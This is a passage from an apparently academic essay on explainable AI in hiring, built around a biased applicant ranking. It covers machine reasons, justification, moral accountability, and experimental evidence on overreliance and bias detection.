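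Sometimes a further why-question does have a good answer. Suppose the system has found that applicants with April's combination of excellent grades and languages tend to leave soon for better jobs. If asked why this counts against her, someone can reply that the company wants managers who stay. That is a recognisable reason, and April can dispute it, for instance by pointing out that she has just bought a house nearby. But the system found only the pattern, and a person who knew of the company's concern had to say why it mattered.

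Graff's doctoral dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, supports the objection with a more general argument. Graff argues that no existing AI system has moral reasons, and none will in the foreseeable future, because such systems do not share in our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities and reactions against which words like "reason" have their meaning. The dissertation also develops a formal model of moral reasoning in which reasons have numerical weights and some reasons bear on others, and it sketches how a program could learn the weights by the method engineers use to train neural networks. So Graff does not deny that software can work with the kind of weights and modifiers the functional account requires, but claims that this structure alone does not give the software reasons of its own.

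Graff thinks it matters whether Herbert calls the items on his screen reasons or causes, because talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead users to rely too much on the system. Whether it has these effects is an empirical question. But Herbert may not need the system to have reasons. If he learns that April's postcode lowered her score, he can ask whether an address counts against hiring anyone, and conclude that it does not. To do this, he needs a true causal explanation and his own views about what makes a good manager. This is enough for the weaker version of the hope described at the start, in which the account of the ranking only lets someone find a reason.

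### Justifying the decision instead

Babic and colleagues also deny that post hoc methods supply motivating reasons, but on different grounds. They object that the features LIME and SHAP report need not be the ones that determined the model's output, and they say this criticism does not depend on whether machines have beliefs or intentions. At most, they argue, such a method gives a normative reason. Even that would be partly luck, because the method selects features for how well they reproduce the output, which is not reliably connected to what is morally relevant.

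They conclude that people should ask whether a system's decisions can be justified instead of asking what produced them. They compare this to an appeal in an American court, where the appellate judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors. She does not try to find out what went on in the trial judge's mind, which may not be clear even to him. They also point out that a transparent rule can be a bad one, and that understanding it can give people a reason to distrust it. In their example, everyone can read the algorithm that allocates donated organs, and it weighs all the proper medical factors, but it also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

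Babic and colleagues' main case is a patient called Tom, who demands to know why an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how well he would cope with major surgery, and how long he could expect to live compared with the other patients. It might also include commitments that hold whatever the consequences, such as never taking his race into account. In an extreme version of the case, the queue consists of 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 Black patients, including Tom, in their twenties and in good health. The white patients occupy the first 50 places, and Tom is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this.

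The example is weaker than it first appears. Race, age and health coincide completely in it, so putting the sickest, the oldest or the white patients first would produce the same queue. These rules are very different morally. When the paper discusses a flu outbreak, it accepts that treating the sickest first could be justified despite a severe racial imbalance, if white patients really were sicker. For kidneys there are good medical arguments against that policy, but nobody can make them without knowing that it was the policy, which the queue alone does not show.

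The paper considers the defence that a random process, such as a coin flip, produced the queue. Random allocation would be procedurally neutral, although the paper doubts that it is an acceptable way to distribute organs in ordinary circumstances. A fair random ordering would put all 50 white patients ahead of all 50 Black patients about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Anyone who offered this defence to Tom would have to show him how the process worked.

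So a justification often needs facts about how the system reaches its decisions, especially if it includes the commitment that race must play no part in them. Babic and colleagues allow for this, saying that a justification can come from the process, the outcomes or both. The hospital could get those facts without an explanation of Tom's individual result, by running the algorithm on pairs of invented patients who differ only in race.

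The comparison with appeals has a limit that matters for April. The paper concedes in a footnote that an appellate judge would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and discrimination is like the bribe. Herbert's company might have had grounds for preferring another applicant good enough to satisfy any review, and still have turned April down because she is Black. Her complaint would be about the actual reason for the decision, which a justification put together afterwards could hide.

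The division between explaining and justifying may also be less sharp than the paper suggests. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that XAI can provide reasons that justify the outputs of opaque systems and that others can examine. He is writing about AI in science, where he notes that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even when people do all the work. XAI could also provide such reasons in hiring, within limits. A feature list that mentions experience abroad gives Herbert a possible justification, which he can support or reject on other evidence. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is closer to Babic and colleagues. She argues that what people want from explanations is difficult and perhaps impossible to get from automated systems, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

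### Whether human deciders are any clearer

If machines fail to give their true reasons, people often do too. An earlier paper by Zerilli and three co-authors, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), reviews evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems of its own. It raises the concern that the standard for automated decisions is unrealistically high because people overestimate how transparent human deciders can be. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* states their argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

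The second premise is doubtful. If managers often do not know why they reject people, one could just as well conclude that companies should demand more of managers too. There may also be grounds for treating managers and algorithms differently. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* objects to the first premise. The paper accepts that people's stated reasons may be a poor guide to what caused their decisions. But someone who has explained a decision will often regulate her later thoughts and actions to fit the explanation. If Herbert tells April that he rejected her because she lacked experience abroad, he has some incentive to apply the same standard to the next applicant, even if he made the reason up on the spot. The made-up reason may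 still guide his later decisions. If he then hires a man who has never left the country, April can confront him with what he said.

Explanation systems lack this feature. A hiring model with fixed parameters may well be more consistent than Herbert, because identical files get the same score whenever they are scored. But explaining one score does not affect the next. Babic and colleagues describe two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey, for whom LIME would report different weights. If Steve's explanation emphasises income and Stacey is refused despite a higher income, the system has not broken a rule, because it never had one of that kind.

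When someone gives a reason, people normally have good grounds to expect that it will guide that person's later conduct. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* warns that explainable AI may create this expectation where it is unwarranted. This makes Graff's worry about false expectations more specific. A user who reads "rejected for lack of experience abroad" may assume that the system will apply the same requirement to other applicants.

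How much this shows depends on how often people regulate themselves. The claim is only that they do so frequently, and that human decisions are therefore sometimes much more transparent than algorithmic ones. If Herbert forgets what he told April, or finds a new reason for each applicant, he is about as opaque as the system, although other people can still criticise him for it.

### Models that state reasons

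Language models explain their outputs in sentences like those Herbert would write, rather than in a list of weights. If April asks a language model why experience abroad matters, it will answer that question and any follow-ups. These answers satisfy Graff's interpretative condition only if they are accurate, and Sarkar observed that a model asked to explain an earlier output simply generates more text.

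Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies a test that does not depend on what caused the output. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that giving a reason means taking on commitments. A speaker can lose the right to a claim when it proves incompatible with something else she has said, and must then repair or withdraw it. Muhammad examines one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. One answer can't show much about language models in general, but the test suits decisions about many applicants, where a stated reason ought to apply to more than one of them.

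In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model that judged the same debts in opposite ways would fail this test. A loan officer who had said both things would have to take one of them back. The model processed each version separately, so it could not detect the conflict. A bank could change this by storing the model's stated reasons and requiring it to check each new application against them. Those reasons would then influence later decisions, which would supply much of what is missing according to the regulative argument. A defender of the functional account could welcome this as a system responding to its own earlier reasons. Graff could answer that the bank had made the commitment and was using software to keep it.

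Hornischer and Leitgeb instead look for reasons inside the network, in the propositions that its neurons support, such as that an image shows the digit 2 or that a text expresses a negative sentiment. Their method only requires running the network forward, and they report that networks can learn to strengthen these reasons. For the functional account, this is an advance on a stand-in model because the weights belong to the network that produced the output.

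But these are reasons to believe that something is true. A neuron might provide a strong reason to believe that April resembles people the company rejected in the past, but that is not yet a reason to reject her. Hornischer and Leitgeb also count it as a success if the structure of reasons in the model matches the structure in the source of its data. If the data come from managers who held being Black against applicants, a model that matches them well will do the same. Their method might help April discover this, but the company would still have to find out whether anything in her file counted against hiring her.

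## How an explanation could make the decision-maker responsible

If Herbert learned why the system ranked April low, he could look for reasons in that explanation, whether or not the system had any of its own. The philosophers who devised the case think the explanation would also affect whether April can blame him. They argue that without it, nobody may be morally accountable for discriminating against her, and that an explanation can make Herbert accountable. Their argument has six steps.

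1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, it is desirable that some person be morally accountable for it.
2. If software takes the decision alone, the only candidates are people who acted earlier, such as developers and buyers, and often none of them is accountable for this particular wrong.
3. So a person should usually take the final decision, with the software only advising.
4. That person is accountable for a wrong only if she is in a position to know her action under the description that makes it wrong.
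5. Often she is not in that position unless she knows why the software gave its advice.
6. So she often needs an explanation of the advice. A reason explanation suits her best, because people already use reasons to settle disagreements.

The argument allows for exceptions. A self-driving car may have no time to hand control to a person, let alone to explain why. If such cars are much safer than human drivers, it may be right to accept that nobody is accountable for some accidents.

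### Why Herbert and not the developers

The first step depends partly on incentives. A manager who expects blame for a discriminatory rejection will probably take more care. If people could blame only the vendor, every company that bought the system could use it carelessly for as long as it stayed on the market.

The other ground is justice. The philosophers compare April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster and has nobody to be angry with. But people built, bought and used the system that harmed April, and it seems that she should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. The comparison shows that April has a complaint that Berta lacks, but not that it must be against someone at fault, since a company can apologise and pay compensation even if all its staff acted properly.

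Blaming the developers or buyers can be difficult for several reasons. A company can easily excuse itself when so many people contributed. The developers and buyers may also have had no way to foresee the wrong. A well-tested system can fail when an applicant has an unusual combination of features, and developers often cannot check for bias against a group because their data do not record who belongs to it. Finally, even the least biased system that anyone could build may put a small group at a disadvantage, such as Black queer women from poor families, and in that case its developers and buyers would have done nothing wrong.

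The point about foresight is weaker than it looks for race and sex. A vendor could run the paired test described earlier without knowing the race of any real applicant, and if it skips the test, it is at fault for not knowing about the bias. But testers find only the biases they think to look for, so some wrongs will remain that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Unlike the developers, Herbert has April's file and the system's advice in front of him before anything happens to her.

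### Rejecting April and discriminating against her

A single action can have several true descriptions. When John pressed a button he thought was a light switch, he also started a treadmill, but he knew only that he was pressing a button. Herbert's decision is both a rejection of April and, because the system is biased, an act of discrimination against her. He can know only that he is rejecting her, and since a trustworthy body accredited the system, his ignorance of the discrimination is not his fault. On this argument, he is therefore not accountable for it.

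If an explanation showed Herbert that April's race had lowered her score, he could no longer claim not to know. Often, though, the system will have used proxies for race, such as a combination of her university, her hobbies and her postcode. He might then notice that the university is a historically Black college and that the postcode belongs to a mostly Black neighbourhood. He still would not be sure that the system had discriminated, but he would at least be in a position to know that following its advice might well be discriminatory, and he could check how it had ranked similar applicants.

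Such an explanation may do more to prevent the wrong than to make someone blameworthy for it. If Herbert is decent, he will ignore the ranking once he learns that race lowered April's score. He becomes blameworthy only if he learns this and follows the ranking anyway.

An explanation can instead give the decision-maker a better excuse. If Herbert reads a true counterfactual that mentions only April's years of experience, he has more reason than before to think the ranking fair. The fifth and sixth steps therefore need an explanation that would reveal any discrimination, which is much more than current methods can guarantee.

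### When Herbert and the ranking disagree

The philosophers' second argument for explanations does not depend on discrimination. Suppose Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system's top three does not include her. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and he could reasonably change his mind.

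Perhaps Herbert is right and the system has a bug or a bias. Or perhaps it has detected something he missed, for instance that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, he cannot tell which, so he may wrong April by dropping her or harm the company by keeping her. According to the argument, either choice would be arbitrary, and he cannot guide his decision by his aim of finding the best candidate. A malicious Herbert who wanted the company to get a bad manager would have the same problem. In both cases, he does not know his options under the descriptions that matter, so he is not accountable for the choice.

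This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a person to decide with the help of unexplained advice. The advice is useless when it agrees with what Herbert already thinks, and it undermines his responsibility when it disagrees, which is the only time it could improve his decision.

An explanation is supposed to help by showing what Herbert and the system disagree about. In a disagreement of fact, they rely on different information. Herbert may believe that April has more experience than her rivals while the system's data show less, in which case he can recheck her CV. In a disagreement of relation, they rely on the same facts but differ over what those facts support, how much weight each one has, or whether one cancels another. The quick departures of similar applicants and the bribe in the toy model are both examples.

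Herbert can't settle a disagreement of relation by looking at the CV again. If he learns that the system treats April's combination of strengths as a sign that she will leave, he still doesn't know whether applicants like her do tend to leave. He would have to ask how many the company had hired and how long they stayed. Then he would have to decide whether two excellent years from April would be worth more than ten ordinary ones from somebody else.

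### Whether a good record is enough

The dilemma leaves out what Herbert may know about the system's record. Suppose the only question is whether each applicant belongs in the top three. The system is right 90% of the time and Herbert 70%, and their errors are independent. They will then agree on about 66% of applicants (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and when they agree they will be right about 95% of the time, compared with 70% for Herbert alone. Herbert can therefore use their agreement to identify which cases need no further work.

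They will disagree about the other 34%, and the system will be right in about 79% of those cases (0.27 out of 0.34). If Herbert knows these figures and has no special information about April, following the ranking is a sensible bet rather than an arbitrary choice.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a view of this kind for medicine, called computational reliabilism. On this view, people can be justified in believing a result because the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) explains that reliability depends not only on test scores but also on how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and on what experts know about the subject. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it did well on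 a technical test, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality.

An average can also be misleading. If the system in the example were right only 60% of the time about Black women, and Herbert were still right 70% of the time, then when they disagreed about a Black woman, the system would be right in about 39% of cases, and Herbert should trust his own judgment. He could learn this from accuracy figures for each group, without an explanation of April's score.

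But Herbert can know that the system is reliable without knowing whether he is discriminating. A system that is right nine times out of ten may still have marked April down because of her race. Herbert would have an excuse, because it would be reasonable for him to follow the system. So a good record can answer the argument from disagreement, but not the argument from discrimination.

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) accepts that validation alone may be enough for doctors to rely on an AI system for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. Supporters of relying on validation alone point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they work. But if a system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts,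 she will want to know why this is better than a less drastic treatment, and hearing that the system is usually right does not help her decide.

Herbert and April are not deciding together, so this argument does not apply directly to hiring. Holm's point that statistical information cannot determine what to do without some view of what matters does apply. A patient may refuse the treatment with the best survival rate because it would end an activity central to her life. A ranking of applicants already contains such a judgment, such as how much long service matters, and Herbert may not share it.

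Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what a person should do with her own reasons when a system is more reliable than she is. According to the track-record argument, she should set them aside, because mixing them with the system's verdict would only make her less accurate. Lange disagrees. The system may have missed something she knows, and its general success can lead her to assume that it has taken everything into account. He thinks its output should be one reason among others. She should defer to it by default, but hold back in four situations:

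- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This lets Herbert handle the disagreement without an explanation of the score. If April impressed him at interview and the system had only her CV, he has a reason that was not based on information the system had. If he is relying on her grades and languages, which are in the file, he should defer, provided the system is an authority. He needs to know what information the system had, but not how the system weighed it. But Lange adds that few current systems meet the standard for such authority, which includes sustained accuracy and continuing checks.

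### Decisions that nobody can check

A hiring system may be unable to meet that standard. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) distinguishes outputs that people can verify from outputs they cannot. A biopsy will show whether a program was right to classify a mole as cancerous, but no test will show whether a program picked the best candidate for a job, because even if she does well, someone the company turned down might have done better. The figures of 90% and 70% above depend on there being a correct answer that somebody could look up, and Herbert's question may not have one.

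Robbins argues that post hoc explanations have no ethical value and cannot help even here, where an explanation might seem most valuable. He compares them to an outside committee's guess about why a hiring committee chose someone, based only on the applications and the result. Nobody could check the guess. The system may also be using a combination of features that no explanation can put into words, but that people would find unacceptable if they understood it.

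This is a strong argument against treating an explanation that shows no problem as proof that a decision was fair. It is weaker against an explanation that points to a problem, because Herbert can check it. If a method indicates that April's postcode lowered her score, he can change the postcode and run the system again, so he doesn't have to take the explanation on trust. Explanations are much better at raising suspicions than at removing them, so they can make Herbert responsible in some cases but cannot show that he bears no responsibility.

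There may be no correct answer, although the disagreement case assumes that either Herbert or the system is wrong. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the reasons for two options often neither make one better than the other nor make them equally good. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but it would be odd to conclude that they have exactly the same value. The same could be true of April and the applicant in third place if she is better with people and he knows the market better. A system that gives each of them a score will still rank one above the other.

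Kozlovski therefore doubts that an explanation should have to state how strong each reason was. If hundreds of variables each contributed a little, singling out a few will mislead, and precise weights may impose a structure that the choice does not have. An explanation might still show that the system did not rely on clearly bad reasons, which Kozlovski thinks may be enough for accountability. Answerability requires more than this. If a system recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another, and the doctor learns only that the first patient's age counted in his favour, she still cannot say why his age outweighed everything that favoured the second patient.

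Such cases also cast doubt on the inference that someone who chooses arbitrarily is not responsible for the choice. The person who chooses the clarinet is responsible for that choice, even though the reasons did not settle it. If Herbert knows how April compares with her rival and just has to choose, he knows what he is doing. Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski discusses, even thinks that a person in this position can create a new reason by committing herself to one option. The problem in the original case is that Herbert cannot see what he is choosing between. An explanation might show him that neither he nor the system has made a mistake and that the choice is his to make.

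### Choosing to rely on the tool

Herbert could also be at fault for relying on a system that he does not understand. In the first version of his story, he reasonably believes that the accredited system has no bias. In the disagreement case, however, he knows that such systems can have hidden bugs and biases, and therefore that following the ranking risks discriminating against someone. If a suspicious postcode can make him responsible by alerting him to a risk, then knowing about the risk in general should also make him responsible to some degree.

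Knowing about a general risk counts for less than a warning about April. A driver who hears his brakes grinding has a reason to stop now, which the general knowledge that cars kill people does not give him. How much blame Herbert deserves depends on what he could easily have done. If he could have asked the vendor for results by race and sex but did not, his ignorance is his own fault, and he is indirectly responsible for the discrimination even without seeing an explanation. If his employer told him to follow the ranking and refused to let him ask, much of the responsibility moves to the employer.

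Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, implies that Herbert is more directly at fault. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. On his view, anyone who makes a potentially harmful decision and cannot explain it does wrong. Herbert may not know that he is discriminating, but he knowingly commits the lesser wrong of turning April down on grounds he cannot state.

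Robbins concludes that people should keep opaque systems away from decisions that need explaining and use them freely elsewhere. His examples include a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected an arrest 30 seconds sooner on average. He thinks it can do no harm, since a patient whose arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But he mentions that operators may rely on it and miss arrests they would otherwise have noticed. Whether a decision needs an explanation can therefore depend on how people use the software.

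He also thinks that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. To check whether an explanation is acceptable, a loan officer must already know which considerations are acceptable, such as a low ratio of debt to savings. But a programmer could then write those considerations into ordinary software, without machine learning.

This argument is too hasty, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones, let alone their weights. Herbert can reject a postcode as a reason, but he could not write a formula for identifying good managers. Robbins allows that an explanation may suggest a consideration nobody had thought of, which people could test and then program. But some considerations, such as whether a cover letter shows good judgment, will not be easy to program.

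### Changing what the software does

Buijsman agrees that the final decision is what people must be able to explain. He argues that even if his opponents are right that only outcomes matter, an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Institutions also need explanations to correct their mistakes. If April accepts the facts but disputes how the company weighed them, she cannot make her case without knowing how it weighed them. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still led to better decisions, there would be no argument from outcomes against using it.

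In his view, what matters most is the role that the software plays. Problems arise when its output answers the same question that the person has to decide. He describes three arrangements that avoid this:

- **Sepsis:** the software suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and the doctors base their diagnosis on the results of those tests.
- **Breast cancer screening:** one radiologist and one AI system examine the images independently, and the patient goes for further tests if either finds something suspicious.
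- **Health insurance:** the software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold, and an employee assesses the rest without its help.

This offers a way out of the dilemma, which rested on the assumption that the software recommends a final decision. Herbert's system could instead suggest questions for April's interview or point out a gap in her file. Herbert would then reach his own judgment and could tell her what he based it on.

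The insurance arrangement is harder to copy because applicants compete for places, whereas paying one customer's claim automatically does not affect anyone else's. If the software sent the highest scorers straight to interview and left the rest to Herbert, those applicants would take places that April might have had. Herbert could explain why he preferred someone else from his own pile, but not why so few places were left. Even in the sepsis case, the software influences which test results the doctors have. Arrangements like these reduce the part of a decision that nobody can explain, but they may not eliminate it.

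### Answering without being at fault

So far the issue has been whether April can blame Herbert. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person can be answerable for a harm without being at fault, if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He takes an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents can rightly ask him to account for his part in it. He may answer simply that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

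Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone fails to do what he has reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, once the driver has failed to keep the child safe, he should answer to the parents. This differs from strict liability in law, where it makes no difference whether someone can show he took care. The driver can escape blame by showing this, but he still owes the parents an answer.

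Herbert seems to meet both of Kiener's conditions. His decision helped cause the discrimination, and guarding against discrimination is part of a human resources manager's job. If so, he is answerable for it even though he could not have known about it, and the fourth step of the original argument does not excuse him. Others, such as the vendor's engineers and the system's testers, may be answerable too. Kiener holds that a small contribution can weaken a person's obligation to answer but does not remove it. He therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, though this abundance makes responsibility harder to deal with in practice.

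Shoemaker would disagree, since he holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. One could also say that the driver has acquired a duty to the parents without being responsible for the death. Either way, it seems clear that he owes the parents something, and that Herbert owes April something too.

Without an explanation, Herbert can tell April only that he trusted an accredited system, checked what he could, and is sorry. This is more than Berta can get from anyone, but April still does not learn what counted against her. An explanation could let Herbert tell her that, even if he got it only after rejecting her. It could make him to blame for the discrimination only if he had it before he decided and followed the ranking anyway.

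## What happens when people decide with explanations

According to the responsibility argument, an explanation matters because it can enable Herbert to notice that the system's advice is wrong or biased. Experiments can test whether this happens. Participants typically make a series of judgments with known answers, such as what an apartment sold for, while an AI system gives them advice that is sometimes wrong. Only some participants see an explanation of the advice. If the argument is right, they should follow good advice at least as often as the others and bad advice less often. Researchers call it overreliance when people follow a system's output even though it is wrong.

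### Catching a model's mistakes

Even a model that anyone can read may not help people catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. In the first, 1,250 people looked at the same New York apartments, and all except a comparison group also saw a model's predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants also saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone who saw them.

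The participants who saw the two-fact formula understood the model best, in that they could best predict its outputs. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Anyone with the formula could have worked out that the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars. Yet the participants who saw a formula corrected this price less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

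The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference. Herbert might have the same trouble with a points-based score, overlooking something odd in April's file while he checks how the points add up.

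Explanations of single predictions have a different weakness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), they did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of three tasks, compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence level. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school entrance exam questions, with about 100 people in each version of each task. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer were right 88% of the time.

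These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes about books without help, so they may have learned early on not to trust it.

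Even explanations written by a human expert left accuracy about the same, although more participants said that the AI had helped them (on beer reviews, 70%, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence level). Doctors' opinions of explanations may be equally uninformative. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for a series of patients. Advice with a simple explanation influenced them no more than advice without one, and how useful they said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. Herbert's employer therefore can't rely on his opinion to find out whether explanations work.

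There is also evidence that explanations can help. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was wrong in a fifth of the test questions. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. It reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard, and in an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy on those mazes. This is likely because following a highlighted path is much quicker than solving a hard maze, and a path that runs through a wall is plainly wrong. By contrast, when Herbert is given a list of the factors behind April's rank, he can check whether they match her file, but not whether they mean she is a worse manager.

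### Noticing bias

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to Herbert's. They asked 350 people online to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from an AI model deliberately trained to favour men. Among the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. In one version, the model used gender directly, and participants could see each applicant's gender. In the other, it used the applicant's university as a proxy for gender, since some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had contributed to the prediction.

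The chart helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender directly, but made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was when it used the university. In both versions, participants who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who did not, which made their decisions less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

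The chart also made decisions more accurate, but the study used data in which agreeing with the biased model was a good way to be accurate. The researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid late more often than men.

The proxy result weakens the suggestion that Herbert might notice a historically Black college and a mostly Black postcode and become suspicious. Participants had a similar clue in the women's colleges and mostly missed it. When the bias is direct, someone may see that gender counts against an applicant and follow the advice anyway. The explanation has then made that person accountable for a wrong without preventing it. The experiment does not establish how many participants did this, because those who recognised the bias may not be the ones who followed the advice.

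Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model's approval rate for women was too low compared with its rate for men. They also told some participants how strongly each university was associated with gender. Without the charts, people who received both pieces of information rated the university-based model as less fair, but their decisions became no more equal. With the charts, telling people about the bias led them to recognise the unfairness and approve more women. People learned what to look for from statistics about the model as a whole and saw where it applied from the chart, so Herbert would need both.

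Researchers led by Sarah Jabbour asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with image-based explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations.

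The difference of about 2 points between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would fall well short of undoing the damage. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

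### Why higher accuracy may not mean better judgment

Some experiments find that explanations make people more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a gain, but its participants received only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with the AI more often, even a worthless explanation, would have raised their accuracy.

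The same problem arises to a lesser degree whenever the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* lists earlier studies in which people did better with explained advice, and in every one the AI did even better on its own. In one study, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51% of the time without the AI and 75% of the time with it, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

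*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

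What did matter was who was better at the task. When the AI was better, people working with it fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. One study they discuss used the same AI accuracy and the same design for three tasks. Two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
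| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If the company bought the system because it chooses better than Herbert does, he is probably also poor at recognising when to overrule it, and on this evidence an explanation would not make up for that.

The finding about explanations has limits, however, because the experiments with and without them also differed in other ways, and results varied greatly between experiments. A kind of explanation could therefore help with one kind of task without this showing in the average. Later results are at least consistent with the finding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw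 explanations, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

A better test makes the AI wrong so often that agreeing with it does not help. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), did this with 200 people who had to decide whether used cars cost more or less than 15,000 dollars. They altered the data so that half the AI's advice was wrong. About half the participants also saw which features had influenced each of the AI's answers, as calculated by SHAP. Each person judged twelve cars and then filled in a questionnaire.

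The paper describes two opposing effects. Participants who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one (−0.26), after controlling for how much they trusted the AI and how responsible they held it for the result. But these participants also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both went with following wrong advice more often (+0.43). Overall, participants who found the AI more transparent followed wrong advice more often, with a net effect of +0.17.

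The study explains how explanations might cause overreliance but is weak evidence that they do. Only the explanations were assigned at random, and seeing them had a correlation of just 0.105 with switching to a wrong answer, which could well be chance in a sample of 200. The questionnaire also came last, so following the AI may have increased people's trust in it.

Accuracy figures leave out other things that Herbert and April need. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can calculate a team's accuracy only once they know the right answers. A decision-maker cannot tell from this figure whether to follow the advice in front of her. Like the system's own average, the figure can also hide a group for which the person and the AI do badly together.

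### What people learn from explanations

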